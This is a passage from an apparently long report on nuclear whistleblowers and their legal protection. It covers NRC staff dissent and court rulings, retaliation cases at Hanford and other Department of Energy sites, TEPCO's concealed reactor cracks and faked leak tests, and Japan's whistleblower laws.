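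Perkins was the lead author of a 2011 NRC study of floods caused by dam failures, which the agency released in 2012 with large parts blacked out. He complained to the Inspector General that officials had withheld the information to avoid embarrassment. The NRC said it was protecting details that could help an attacker. A dam is a plausible target, so the NRC had a reason for some secrecy, but people living near the plant could not judge the risk without the withheld information.

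In September 2012 Criscione wrote to the NRC's chairman, Allison Macfarlane, about the delay in protecting Oconee, and sent copies to Congress. The letter drew on documents marked for official use only. The Inspector General's office investigated him for releasing it, and federal prosecutors declined to bring charges.

The weakness the engineers reported was real, but they were not the first to find it. The NRC had been pressing Duke Energy, which owned both the plant and the dam, about the flood risk since before the 2011 study. After Fukushima, the agency told all plants to reassess their flood hazards, and Duke added flood protection at Oconee. Fukushima probably did more to cause this than the two engineers did, though their complaints made the NRC's handling of the problem public.

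### The engineers' petition of 2016

In February 2016, seven NRC electrical engineers went outside the internal program and petitioned the agency as private citizens under rule 2.206, the procedure George Galatis had used over Millstone.

Large plants draw power from the grid through three conductors, called phases. In January 2012 an insulator broke at the Byron plant in Illinois and cut one of the three. The other two still carried current, so the plant's protective devices did not detect the fault and the emergency generators did not take over. Motors for safety equipment tripped, and operators took about eight minutes to identify the problem and disconnect the plant from the grid.

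The engineers said that almost every American reactor had the same weakness, and asked the NRC to order owners to fix it promptly or shut down. The NRC already accepted that the weakness existed and had sent plants a bulletin about it in 2012. Owners were installing detection equipment under a voluntary industry program, which the agency let continue instead of ordering shutdowns.

The dispute was therefore mainly about speed. The engineers' petition did not produce the order they wanted, but petitions are public from the start, while the details of a differing professional opinion stay inside the agency until the case closes.

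### What protects an NRC employee

Peck and Criscione both tried to use Section 211. Peck filed a complaint after the NRC rejected his applications for promotion. In *Peck v. U.S. Department of Labor* (2021), the Fourth Circuit ruled that the government is immune from Section 211 complaints. No tribunal decided whether the NRC had retaliated against him.

Criscione sued the NRC in federal court in 2019, alleging discrimination in his pay and terms of employment. The agency raised the same defence, according to *Criscione v. US Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland. The Fourth Circuit's ruling in Peck's case binds that court.

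The Department of Labor once took the opposite view, arguing in a brief that Section 211 waived immunity for both the NRC and the Department of Energy (OSHA, 2009). Under the court's reading, an NRC inspector cannot take a retaliation claim to a Labor Department judge, though a security guard whose work the inspector checks at Diablo Canyon can. Two years after the court's decision, the NRC's 2023 directive still described a complaint under the Energy Reorganization Act as a possible response to reprisal.

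NRC employees must rely mainly on the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers most federal workers. They can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals and can seek a remedy from the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for federal employees. The burdens of proof are much like those in Section 211. But the act mainly protects disclosures of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to the public. An engineer who argues only that the agency chose the weaker of two defensible calculations may not be protected.

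Employees who believe they have suffered reprisal can also go to the Inspector General or use the NRC's own retaliation policy. Most could once use a union grievance procedure too. But in 2025 the agency began deleting from its directives references to the union agreement that "formerly covered most NRC employees," according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for April to September that year.

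### Do NRC staff fear reprisal?

The NRC declined in the 1990s to survey plant workers about fear of retaliation, but its Inspector General has surveyed the agency's own staff about safety culture. The NRC also completed a study of reprisal in June 2018. It used the surveys and the study when it revised its directive on differing professional opinions in 2023. The directive states that managers will not tolerate reprisal but does not report how many employees feared or experienced it.

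The NRC fell on a broader measure of morale, the ranking of the "best places to work" in the federal government. It ranked first from 2007 to 2010 but 23rd of 26 medium-sized agencies in 2023, Lutz and Cole reported. The ranking, which is based on a government-wide survey of employee engagement, is weak evidence about dissent because people can be unhappy about pay or workload without fearing their managers.

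The NRC's chairman told Congress in June that the agency had no confirmed cases in fiscal year 2025 of supervisors failing to meet its standards for protecting whistleblowers (Nieh, 2026). A case is counted only if an employee complains and investigators agree, as with the NRC's count of retaliation at power plants. Under the 2023 directive, the agency can ask the Inspector General how many employees alleged reprisal, how many investigations followed and how many substantiated the claim. Publishing all three numbers would make the reported zero easier to interpret.

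### Faster reviews since March 2026

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to keep a dissent's effect on its schedule proportionate to the safety significance of the issue. On 6 March 2026 the agency introduced much shorter deadlines. Non-concurrences had typically taken 59 business days, and the new goal is 11 to 15. The goal for differing professional opinions fell from 135 business days, including 75 for the panel, to between 11 and 21.

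King told Nuclear News that open debate produces better decisions but that the NRC had been slow to resolve disputes, many of which were "not all that safety significant." The agency now ranks each objection by its importance to safety and checks whether it has already answered the same point. Employees assigned to a review work on nothing else until they finish. The process took an average of 7.5 business days in two trials, both on non-concurrences.

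There is a good case for faster reviews, because some used to last years, and an answer that late might be of little use to the engineer or the plant. The former officials who met Lutz and Cole also wanted the NRC to match its effort to the risk, although one former commissioner warned that "risk is in the eye of the beholder."

That warning concerns the main weakness of the new screening, which is that in many disputes the engineer and the agency disagree about the safety significance itself. A screener who shared the NRC's view of Diablo Canyon could have ranked Peck's opinion low before anyone had examined his argument closely. Two quick trials of non-concurrences are also weak evidence that a panel can check a complicated earthquake analysis in a month.

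### Dissent during the overhaul of the NRC

The new deadlines came during a broader overhaul of the NRC. In May 2025, President Trump gave the agency 18 months to rewrite its regulations and called for fixed licensing deadlines, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). In June he fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had spoken publicly about the agency's independence. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before. Gardner reported for Reuters that nearly 30 former NRC officials and employees condemned the firing.

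The two remaining Democratic commissioners told a Senate committee that September that they could lose their jobs over safety decisions, according to E&E News' *Dem NRC members warn they could be fired over safety decisions*. At the same hearing, the chairman, David Wright, confirmed that representatives of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, had spoken of the NRC "rubber-stamping" the president's nuclear plans. The Washington Examiner's *Regulators fear dismissal if they slow Trump nuclear power plans* reported that Wright said he had pushed back and promised that safety was "not going to be compromised."

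Career officials told ProPublica in March 2026 that some staff feared being fired if they voiced dissent. One official working on the new rules said that colleagues "think twice" before raising a point that the industry or the White House might dislike. The NRC declined to comment. These accounts come from a few people whose names ProPublica withheld, so they don't establish how common the fear is, though employees who fear dismissal would be unlikely to speak under their own names.

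Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued in Utility Dive that many staff would leave if the agency forced them to suppress legitimate concerns. The NRC had a net loss of about 500 employees between July 2024 and June 2026, but most of the losses were voluntary retirements, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power* of September 2026. Some may have left in protest and others for ordinary reasons. ProPublica found that the departures were concentrated among reactor and materials safety staff and people with at least ten years' service. Whatever their reasons for leaving, the agency has fewer experienced engineers to notice mistakes or sit on review panels.

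Someone inside the NRC leaked material from a draft rule on radiation exposure. The Inspector General investigated and found an apparent breach of policy but could not identify the person, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for October 2025 to March 2026. The leak does not prove that the formal routes for dissent have failed, because the person may not have tried them.

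The same report describes an allegation that the NRC had abandoned a long-standing safety goal when it let certain plants test important valves every six years instead of every two. These valves keep high-pressure reactor water out of pipes too weak to hold it. The Inspector General did not substantiate the allegation or find an immediate hazard, but concluded that the NRC had not properly explained its approval and had failed to question the lack of risk information in the application.

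At least one employee formally objected to the February 2026 paper in which NRC staff proposed the 38 percent cut in baseline inspections. The agency kept the non-concurrence private. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, Kaptur and Murray asked for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion on the reforms, along with management's replies. They gave the NRC 15 days to respond to the request, which covers 27 rulemakings.

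## Hanford and the nuclear weapons sites

Unlike the NRC, the Department of Energy owns the nuclear weapons sites it regulates and hires the contractors that run them. GAO's *Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening* (2016) describes this combination as unusual among nuclear operators. A worker who reports a fault at one of these sites may delay a project that the department has promised to finish by a certain date.

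Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium for nuclear weapons from the 1940s to the 1980s. It still has about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body Congress created in 1988, can investigate sites like this one and make recommendations, but it cannot issue safety rules or order the Department of Energy to fix anything.

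Employers can also use security clearances to put pressure on workers. Many jobs require a clearance, so a manager who questions an employee's reliability can put the job at risk without firing anyone. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a tribunal reviewing a federal employee's dismissal could not judge whether the government was right to deny a clearance. A weapons worker may therefore struggle to recover a clearance through a retaliation case. Secrecy also leaves workers with fewer people to turn to, because describing a classified component to a journalist can be a crime.

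### Casey Ruud and Inez Austin

Congress's auditors criticised the department's handling of employee complaints in 1981. Five years later Casey Ruud, a safety auditor for the contractor Rockwell, found serious faults at two Hanford plants that processed plutonium. His findings reached *The Seattle Times*, and in October 1986 the department shut both plants. The immediate reason was that workers had broken rules meant to prevent an accidental nuclear chain reaction, so the audits were probably only part of the cause.

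Ruud testified to Congress in 1987. Westinghouse, which had taken over from Rockwell, laid him off the next year, and he complained to the Department of Labor. He later worked on Hanford's waste problems for Washington State and then for the Department of Energy.

Inez Austin, a Westinghouse engineer, refused in 1990 to approve a plan to pump liquid out of some old waste tanks. She feared an explosion because some of the tanks contained ferrocyanide, which can react violently if it gets hot and dry enough. She later said the company had harassed her and questioned her mental health.

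The safety board had written to the department about ferrocyanide a few months earlier, so Austin was not the first to identify the danger. Later samples showed that most of the chemical had broken down, and the department closed the issue in 1996. Her refusal was still reasonable given what anyone knew in 1990.

### The legal routes since 1992

The Department of Energy adopted its own whistleblower protection rule for contractors' employees, 10 CFR Part 708, in early 1992. Later that year Congress brought most of the same workers under Section 211. In 2013 Congress added a four-year trial law for employees of federal contractors in general, and it made the law permanent in December 2016. The table compares the three.

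| | Section 211 | Part 708 | Contractor reprisal law (41 U.S.C. 4712) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the report | Nuclear safety | Safety, serious lawbreaking, fraud, waste and mismanagement | Much the same, but any violation of a law related to the contract can count |
| Time to complain | 180 days | 90 days | Three years |
| Investigator | OSHA | The Department of Energy's Office of Hearings and Appeals, if the worker asks | The Department of Energy's Inspector General |
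| Hearing | Before a Department of Labor judge | Before a Department of Energy judge | None |
| Moving the case to court | After a year without a final decision | The rule does not say clearly when | After a refusal, or 210 days without an order |
| Can the worker enforce an order in court? | Yes | No | Yes |

Part 708 uses the same burdens of proof as Section 211. It protects reports to the contractor, the department, members of Congress and other officials who oversee the site. In 2016 it did not specifically mention reports to GAO, the Justice Department or a court.

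The last row of the table matters most to a worker who wins. The Department of Energy once awarded a worker named Cornett $300,000 for a contractor's retaliation, but a federal court ruled in 1998 that nothing required the department to enforce its order. The judge called Part 708 a "mere milquetoast of a regulation". The department revised the rule the next year so that it could end a disobedient contractor's contract or refuse to reimburse some of its costs, but it did not have to do either, and workers still could not make it act.

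Throughout the 1990s, Secretaries of Energy promised "zero tolerance" of retaliation. At a House hearing in May 2000, members of Congress and witnesses described further cases, some of them confirmed.

### Walter Tamosaitis and the waste treatment plant

The department plans to turn the waste in Hanford's tanks into glass, which is much less likely to leak. Bechtel began building a plant for this in 2002, with URS as its main subcontractor. Walter Tamosaitis managed research and technology there for URS.

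The plant's design included a pretreatment building to separate the most radioactive waste from the rest. Some of its tanks would stand in sealed rooms that nobody could enter for decades, so the designers chose mixers with no moving parts. A tube draws in waste, and compressed air pushes it back out to stir the tank. If the jets are too weak, heavy particles settle on the bottom. Flammable hydrogen can build up in the settled layer, and in the worst case enough plutonium can collect to start a chain reaction.

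In 2006 an outside panel had named weak mixing as a major problem. Bechtel had until 30 June 2010 to resolve it, and part of its fee depended on doing so. Tamosaitis thought the problem needed more work. On 1 July he brought a list of about 50 unresolved issues to a meeting, and the next day he lost his place on the project. URS kept him on its payroll but moved him to a basement office with little to do, and laid him off in 2013. The companies denied retaliation and said his assignment was already ending.

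Tamosaitis took his concerns to the safety board. In December 2010 the board recommended large-scale tests of the mixers. In June 2011 it reported a "chilled atmosphere" and a "failed safety culture" at the project, and said the department had failed to recognise these problems and had probably contributed to them. Contractor employees who distrusted Bechtel and URS therefore also had good reason to distrust the department, which was their regulator.

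In 2012 the department stopped construction of the pretreatment building while engineers worked on the mixing and other technical problems. They later tested a full-size vessel. The department also decided to treat the less radioactive liquid first, by a route that bypasses the building. The plant began turning that liquid into glass in October 2025, but the pretreatment building remains unfinished.

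These events support Tamosaitis's main claim, that the mixing problem was not ready to be closed in June 2010, but they do not show that the original tanks would have failed. Other experts had identified the problem before him, and the board was already examining the design. His contribution was to show the board how the project treated people who wanted to keep the question open, which technical reviews alone might well not have revealed.

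### The appeal and the settlement

Tamosaitis complained to the Department of Labor in July 2010. After more than a year without a final decision, he used the 2005 amendment to take the case to a federal district court, which ruled for his employer.

The Ninth Circuit partly reversed that ruling in 2014. It found enough evidence for a jury to decide whether Tamosaitis's reports had contributed to his removal. URS argued that it had moved him because Bechtel wanted him gone, but the court did not accept a customer's demand as a sufficient defense on its own. It also held that a worker who takes a Section 211 claim for money damages to federal court has a right to a jury. The court upheld the dismissal of the Department of Energy because Tamosaitis had not waited a full year after naming it in his complaint before suing.

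In August 2015, before a jury had heard the case, the contractor settled for $4.1 million without admitting wrongdoing, and Tamosaitis withdrew his complaints. The settlement was more than ten times the $388,000 total in retaliation penalties at Millstone. But it came five years after he lost his post, and few workers could have afforded to wait that long.

In October 2010, Donna Busche, who managed nuclear safety at the same project for URS, testified to the safety board about the mixing problem. URS dismissed her in February 2014 and denied retaliating. The Secretary of Energy's office asked the department's Inspector General to review the case, but the two contractors withheld several thousand e-mails and other documents, mostly claiming legal privilege. Their contracts required them to hand over even privileged documents for government audits. The Inspector General could not reach a conclusion,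 and department officials thought a subpoena would probably not succeed.

### GAO's review of ten sites

Senators first asked for a review of retaliation at Hanford, and GAO widened it to ten sites, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators decry Energy Department 'war on whistleblowers'*. The auditors read 87 complaints that workers filed under Part 708 from fiscal year 2009 to 2014. They also visited Hanford, Savannah River in South Carolina and Los Alamos in New Mexico. The ten sites had the largest budgets among those with at least one complaint, so the results do not describe the whole weapons complex.

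Workers at ten very large sites filed 87 complaints in six years, or fewer than 15 a year. As with allegations to the NRC, such a low number does not show that retaliation was rare. Some workers who used the program struggled with its court-like procedure. In a random sample of 30 cases, 22 workers appeared to have no lawyer, while lawyers responded for the contractor in 26.

One worker alleged that a contractor had allowed changes to classified weapons drawings without the required approval. The Office of Hearings and Appeals dismissed the complaint because, even if true, the alleged facts did not support a plausible claim. The Inspector General later confirmed that the contractor had allowed the unapproved changes. GAO thought the worker might not have framed the argument well, a problem a lawyer could have fixed.

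Workers could get more help under the newer contractor law because the Inspector General's staff would work out the details of a complaint with them. But the law depended on a clause in each contract, and none of the five Hanford contractors the auditors examined had adopted the clause. By May 2016, only one worker in the department's whole system had filed a case under the law. Department officials said the law added little because Part 708 was already "robust", but they had never evaluated how well Part 708 protected workers.

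### Who pays the lawyers

The Department of Energy usually reimburses a contractor's reasonable legal costs in a whistleblower case, often provisionally while the case is still going on. Federal law generally forbids it to pay for legal work done after a ruling against the contractor, but the contractor can avoid such a ruling by settling.

Suppose a contractor spends $200,000 on lawyers and settles with a worker for $150,000. If the department finds the costs reasonable, taxpayers may cover the full $350,000. The worker may have to cover $50,000 in legal fees out of the settlement. Under the newer law, the department can reimburse the contractor for the $150,000 settlement only if the worker had very little chance of winning.

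Reimbursement is normal in these contracts, and contractors would probably charge more if they had to bear every legal risk. But reimbursement weakens one of their few financial reasons to avoid retaliation. The department is supposed to check such payments, yet its Inspector General found that the department had reimbursed three whistleblower settlements, totaling more than $1.8 million, without evidence of a proper review.

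Penalties did little to make up for this. In 20 years the Department of Energy issued two violation notices for retaliation, in 2005 and 2008. In 2013 it decided that it had lacked a proper legal basis for treating retaliation as a nuclear safety violation, because it had announced that position in a policy statement rather than a regulation.

### Surveys by contractors and by outsiders

After the safety board's report on the waste treatment plant, the department examined whether other sites had similar problems. Its independent oversight office, with outside experts, reviewed five sites in 2012 and 2013. Between 62 and 92 percent of employees answered the surveys. At four of the sites, 60 to 70 percent of the contractors' employees who replied agreed that management did not tolerate retaliation. The rest may include people with no opinion, but the results are still poor because every contractor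 would claim that it does not tolerate retaliation.

The department and its contractors also assessed themselves at 12 sites, but the assessments were often poorly done. Some survey writers had little experience, and some questions were leading. Employees at some sites logged in through a screen warning that the employer might monitor their activity. One organisation considered a 25 percent response rate good.

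At Savannah River, replies to an earlier survey dropped off within hours of an employee asking whether the folder storing them was really anonymous. Only 18 of 97 people answered. At Hanford, officials stopped a 2012 survey after discovering they could link answers to names. When they ran it again, some managers reportedly pressed employees for favourable answers, and the consultant destroyed the written comments, possibly to protect the people who wrote them.

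Contractors also interpreted the results more favorably than the department's independent reviewers did. At the waste treatment plant, the contractor drew positive conclusions when 63 to 74 percent of employees said they could raise concerns without fear. When the reviewers asked a similar question, 72 to 80 percent answered favorably, but the reviewers concluded that the subject needed attention.

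The department's own experts warned in February 2014 against drawing firm conclusions from the self-assessments. In its summary report three months later, the department omitted that warning and praised the "valuable insights" from the self-assessments. It then planned to keep relying on contractors to assess themselves.

Some internal channels were also not fully independent. Several contractors had placed their employee concerns programs in the legal or personnel office, which may have to defend the company against a worker who raises a concern. One program manager said the company's general counsel had pressed her to change a finding that confirmed safety violations. The department ran a separate program for contractors' workers, but it sometimes sent their concerns back to the contractor and was not required to ask the workers first.

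At one site, a contractor used the Freedom of Information Act to get records of an employee's dealings with the department's program. It then warned staff at a general meeting not to use the program, and its employees raised far fewer concerns afterward. The department's program manager there told the auditors, "if I had a concern, I would not use it." These accounts come from a few sites, and some sources asked for anonymity.

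### The department's response

The department accepted five of GAO's six recommendations. It rejected the sixth, a full evaluation of the newer contractor law, arguing that it had no authority over its Inspector General's work. GAO replied that the department, not the Inspector General, was responsible for putting the law into contracts.

The Department of Energy had aimed only to propose a regulation on penalties by December 2017, but Milano (2017) reported in January of that year that it had already adopted a final rule allowing fines for retaliation over nuclear safety concerns. *Revisions to the DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* (2019) also updated Part 708, effective October 2019. Nearly eight years after the review, Senator Charles Grassley complained that the recommendation about independent surveys was one of three still open.

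Workers at the weapons sites and laboratories still use Part 708. The Department of Energy's *In the Matter of Addam Pack* (2026) concerned a man who said Kiewit Nuclear Solutions had retaliated after he reported problems with safety procedures at a spent fuel project in Idaho. The first decision came six months after the case was filed. Thompson (2025) took 18 months to decide *In the Matter of Curtis Hall II*, a complaint about a dismissal at Hanford.

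Micheal Ramirez complained in May 2025 about Triad, which runs Los Alamos. According to an interim ruling by the Department of Energy, he said he had told two colleagues that they had failed to come to the scene of a contamination incident in January 2024, and had not made sure the room was clean after an earlier one. The department issued *In the Matter of Micheal Daniel Ramirez* (2026) in August, almost 15 months after his complaint. Such a wait is long for someone without a job, but shorter than many at the Department of Labor.

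The newer law is also in use. The Department of Energy's Office of Hearings and Appeals decided *In the Matter of Stephen Christopher* (2026) in September, ten weeks after the Inspector General reported on the complaint.

### The UCOR ruling of October 2026

United Cleanup Oak Ridge (UCOR) demolishes old weapons buildings and manages waste at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. On 29 October 2026 a National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) judge ruled in a case against UCOR. The NLRB docket, *United Cleanup Oak Ridge LLC*, lists the charges under the National Labor Relations Act, which protects union activity and workers who act together over their working conditions. The ruling was so not a finding under Section 211 or Part 708.

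Bureaucracy Times' *DOE Celebrated Its Nuclear Cleanup Contractor's Safety Record* (2026), an article on a small news site, reported that the judge found UCOR had unlawfully disciplined, transferred, suspended and eventually fired employees. One of them, Patricia Sexton, operated equipment at the site's landfills. In October 2022 she and several colleagues met the company's president to discuss promotions, safety and other complaints. Sexton said the landfill had no water truck available to keep down dust. She also said she would stop filling in voluntary safety cards if managers did not fix the problems workers reported on them.

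Two days later UCOR gave her a last-chance warning for refusing to follow safety rules. It was her first disciplinary action, and the company had not interviewed her. According to the site, the judge found the warning unlawful but did not find that UCOR had falsified safety records, mishandled radioactive material or broken nuclear safety rules.

Sexton's case shows why the choice of law matters. A complaint about dust and promotions might not count as a nuclear safety complaint under Section 211, but the labour law protects employees who raise such matters as a group. That law gives less protection to an engineer who objects alone to a calculation. Another UCOR worker, Jon Sharpe, did use Part 708, but Thompson (2024) denied his complaint in *In the Matter of Jon B. Sharpe*. Sharpe appealed within the department (Department of Energy, *In the Matter of Jon B. Sharpe*, 2024).

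Nine days before the October ruling, the Department of Energy had praised UCOR for more than 1.3 million safe working hours. The praise and the ruling could both be accurate, because injury figures do not measure whether people feel free to complain, and most of the disputed events took place in 2022 and 2023. The first charge dates from December 2022, according to the NLRB, so the workers waited almost four years for a judge's decision. That decision is only a recommended order, which either side can challenge before the Board in Washington, as the NLRB's *Administrative Law Judge Decisions* explains. The case was still open in November 2026.

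## Japan: the falsified inspections at TEPCO

In July 2000, Kei Sugaoka, a Japanese-American inspector who had worked at the Fukushima Daiichi plant for General Electric (GE), wrote to the Japanese government accusing the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), of hiding cracks in a reactor. He had very little legal protection when he wrote. Onishi and Belson, in *Culture of Complicity Tied to Stricken Nuclear Plant*, ranked the cover-up his letter exposed as the worst in the history of Japanese nuclear power.

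### The steam dryer

A steam dryer removes water from a reactor's steam before it reaches the turbines. GE inspected the dryer in Daiichi's first reactor in 1989. Sugaoka wrote that he had to sign an inspection report that left out cracks in six places, which were bad enough to require a new dryer. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *東京電力（株）の点検作業不正記載について* (2002), an official summary of the affair, quotes this part of the letter. Reuters Events' *Tokyo Electric Power has a history of mismanagement and serious safety lapses* reports that he was also ordered to cut footage of cracks from a video for regulators. It dates his discovery to 1998, but official records put it in 1989.

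TEPCO's own investigation later confirmed much of the charge. TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified* acknowledges that the company told the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, then the nuclear safety regulator, about only the more serious cracks and gave a false date for their discovery. Welders repaired three other cracks underwater, but TEPCO kept no record of the work. The company also ordered GE staff to revise the inspection report.

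### Two years of questions

The ministry received the letter on 3 July 2000 and telephoned TEPCO the next day. The company replied within a day that its files showed three cracks and that it had reported the two it thought mattered. It could not say whether a video had existed, because it no longer had to keep such records. TEPCO had replaced the dryer in 1991, so the ministry's staff could examine only paperwork and scrapped parts when they visited the plant in September, and they found nothing wrong.

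TEPCO's September 2002 report describes what followed. On 25 December 2000, the ministry gave the company a written request for information under the nuclear reporting law. TEPCO objected that the procedure was unclear, but took the document. In January 2001, a new regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), took over the case. In June, NISA told TEPCO to seek information from GE. GE's local subsidiary replied that the person responsible for the inspection had left.

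In October 2001, 15 months after the letter arrived, NISA decided to question GE itself. GE found a 1989 inspection report that TEPCO said it had not known about, and in February 2002 asked TEPCO's permission to hand it over. In March GE told NISA that other inspection reports might also contain false entries. By May it had listed 24 more cases, and the total eventually reached 29. NISA and TEPCO made the affair public on 29 August 2002, almost 26 months after Sugaoka wrote.

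Sugaoka's letter started the inquiry, but GE's records disproved TEPCO's account. The ministry had failed with a similar tip in 1998, when it received anonymous information about cracks in Daiichi's second reactor and sent inspectors. TEPCO had mentions of the cracks deleted from an English-language report so that it would match the Japanese version the inspectors would check.

### Who gave TEPCO his name

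Sugaoka signed his letter and gave his address. In August 2000 he told officials he did not want to be identified. But by 13 November, when he sent a second report about a wrench left in a reactor, he had said officials could reveal his identity to the people concerned.

With its December request, the ministry gave TEPCO documents that he had signed and records of his conversations with officials that named him, according to The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002). Ministry officials were responsible for the leak, although the newspaper attributed it to NISA, which did not exist until the following month and later answered for it.

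Yoshihiko Sasaki, speaking for NISA, told parliament in November 2002 that Sugaoka had agreed to be named after finding a new job. He still accepted that the disclosure had been highly inappropriate and expressed regret. An outside committee reviewing the investigation had already found that TEPCO did not need a legible signature to look into the complaint, and had objected even more strongly to the ministry's disclosure of private information.

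His consent makes the disclosure less of a betrayal than the first news reports suggested, but it does not explain why the ministry gave TEPCO information that would not help the company search its files. Tanabe's 2006 article on nuclear regulation and corporate compliance, *規制システムと企業コンプライアンス活動との協働*, blamed the system more than the individuals. Only four officials handled such reports in 2001, all of them alongside other work. The regulator wrote its first procedures in January 2001, a month after giving TEPCO the papers, and they contained little on privacy beyond a general instruction to protect it.

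### What TEPCO had hidden

The 29 suspected cases involved 13 reactors at TEPCO's three nuclear plants, Fukushima Daiichi, Fukushima Daini and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. TEPCO admitted improper conduct in 16 of them, at 11 reactors. Nine of the 16 concerned the core shroud, a steel cylinder that surrounds the fuel and guides the flow of cooling water.

GE often recorded shroud cracks in its English reports, but the Japanese versions left them out. Some methods were cruder. In 1993 workers fitted clamps to a cracked cooling pipe in Daiichi's first reactor and painted the clamps black so nobody would notice them. At the second reactor, staff used a metal plate to hide cracks in an old shroud before the ministry inspected it.

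NISA first dated the false records to the late 1980s and 1990s, but TEPCO's list includes cases from 2001. In May of that year the company confirmed cracks at Daini's third reactor, but told the government it had found them on 6 July. In October it omitted earlier signs of cracks at three reactors from a report on its inspection plans. The concealment continued even though TEPCO was answering questions about Sugaoka's letter in an open investigation throughout this period.

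Many people must have known about at least some of it, since GE's staff wrote reports on the cracks and TEPCO interviewed about 70 people during its investigation. Yet the official accounts mention only two tips from insiders, Sugaoka's and the anonymous one in 1998. They do not explain why the others kept quiet. Some may have been afraid, and others may have agreed with TEPCO that the cracks were harmless.

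### How dangerous the cracks were

Nuclear Engineering International reported that TEPCO had repaired or replaced 18 of the 29 suspect components by August 2002. GE's engineers judged that the 11 still in use were safe, and NISA announced that none posed an immediate serious risk. NIRS, an American anti-nuclear group, objected that NISA had relied on TEPCO's calculations. This is a fair criticism of the regulator's independence, but it doesn't show that the calculations were wrong.

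In October 2002 NISA sorted the 29 cases as follows:

- Six may have broken the rules on technical standards or record-keeping.
- Five may have involved false reports to the government, or a failure to make reports that it had asked for.
- Five were poor inspection practice.
- In 13, NISA found no problem.

Japanese law gave TEPCO a reason to hide harmless cracks. Plants had to keep important structures in the reactor to the standard for new ones, so even a crack that engineers could safely monitor was a violation. TEPCO's investigation found that maintenance staff wanted above all to finish inspections on schedule, and had come to believe that they did not have to report faults that did not affect safety. Parliament later changed the law to let companies keep using a cracked part if they assessed how the crack would grow.

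The regulator, NISA, saw streaky patterns during inspections in 2001 but did not recognise them as cracks, according to The Japan Times' *Agency admits errors in reactor inspections* (2003).

Sugaoka's letter did not mention the most serious deception. On 25 October 2002 TEPCO reported that staff had faked leak tests on the containment of Daiichi's first reactor in 1991 and 1992. The containment is the sealed structure meant to hold in radioactive material during an accident, and it was allowed to leak no more than 0.5 percent a day. Workers had pumped in compressed air during the tests to make the leak look smaller. Unlike the concealment of the shroud cracks, the faked tests left a main safety barrier without a valid test.

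### Resignations and shutdowns

On 2 September 2002 TEPCO announced that its chairman, its president, the executive vice president for nuclear power and two advisers would resign, according to its *Outline of Related Events*. The company later disciplined 35 people. The government disciplined six of its own officials, including the head of NISA.

The government planned to suspend Daiichi's first reactor for a year over the faked leak tests. TEPCO also stopped its other reactors for inspections, and by mid-April 2003 all 17 were shut down. Three other power companies disclosed previously unreported cracks, though NISA found no false records in those cases.

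The government ordered another review of old data in December 2006, and TEPCO then found that it had falsified technical data nearly 200 times between 1977 and 2002, Dawn reported. In *検査データの改ざんに係る追加の報告徴収についての報告* (2007), TEPCO set out to explain why its 2002 check had missed tampering that affected 13 reactors.

### The accident in 2011

The hidden cracks did not cause the Fukushima disaster, which began when an earthquake and tsunami cut off the plant's power. TEPCO had replaced the cracked dryer two decades earlier and had also replaced the cracked shrouds in all three reactors that melted down.

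A commission appointed by parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima accident was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The inspection scandal was an earlier example of a regulator depending too much on TEPCO, but the commission attributed the loss of reactor cooling to the earthquake and tsunami.

TEPCO's own explanation suggests a similar motive in both cases. In October 2012 it admitted that it had known its defences against natural disasters were inadequate, and had feared having to shut the plant until it improved them, according to Yahoo News' *Fukushima operator admits downplaying tsunami risk* (2012). Reluctance to stop a reactor also lay behind the false inspection reports. This does not show that a better response to Sugaoka would have led TEPCO to build a higher sea wall.

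### Japan's whistleblower laws

Japan had adopted a nuclear whistleblower rule seven months before Sugaoka wrote. Parliament added it to the reactor regulation law after workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura accidentally started a nuclear chain reaction in September 1999. The rule let workers report violations to the government and made it a crime for a nuclear operator to punish them for doing so.

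Contractors' employees could use the rule, but the ban on retaliation applied only to the operators. Tanabe thought that if a contractor dismissed a worker on its own initiative, the contractor would probably escape punishment and the worker would have no protection. The rule also set up no procedure for recovering a job or lost pay. It therefore offered little to Sugaoka, a former employee of a contractor.

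| Law | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor regulation law | Amended December 1999 | Nuclear workers may report violations to the government. An operator that retaliates faces a fine of up to ¥1 million, and a person responsible up to a year in prison. |
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Passed 2004, in force April 2006 | Dismissing an employee for a protected report is void, in any industry. |
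| First major amendment | Passed June 2020, in force June 2022 | Protection extends to executives and to people who left within the past year. Employers with more than 300 workers must set up a reporting system, and its staff can be fined for revealing who made a report. |
| Second major amendment | Passed June 2025, in force 1 December 2026 | Retaliatory dismissal or discipline becomes a crime. Protection extends to freelancers, and employers may not try to identify a whistleblower without good reason. |

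The 2004 Act applied to employers generally, including the contractors that the nuclear rule had left out. But it set no penalties for employers that broke it, and Amato (2020), in *Key Changes to Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act Require Stronger Compliance*, noted that critics had called it "toothless". It covers only reports about offences under roughly 490 listed laws, according to *Japanese whistleblower protection law adds criminal penalties*, a page by WeMoral, which sells reporting systems.

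The 2025 amendment is much stronger. It allows fines of up to ¥30 million for companies and presumes that a dismissal or disciplinary action within a year of a report is retaliation, according to DLA Piper's *Amendments to the Whistleblower law in Japan create new obligations*. Agreements that obstruct lawful reporting are void. Baker McKenzie's *Japan 2026 guidelines update for Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 December 2026, so there is no record yet of how well these rules work.

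### Use of the nuclear channel since 2002

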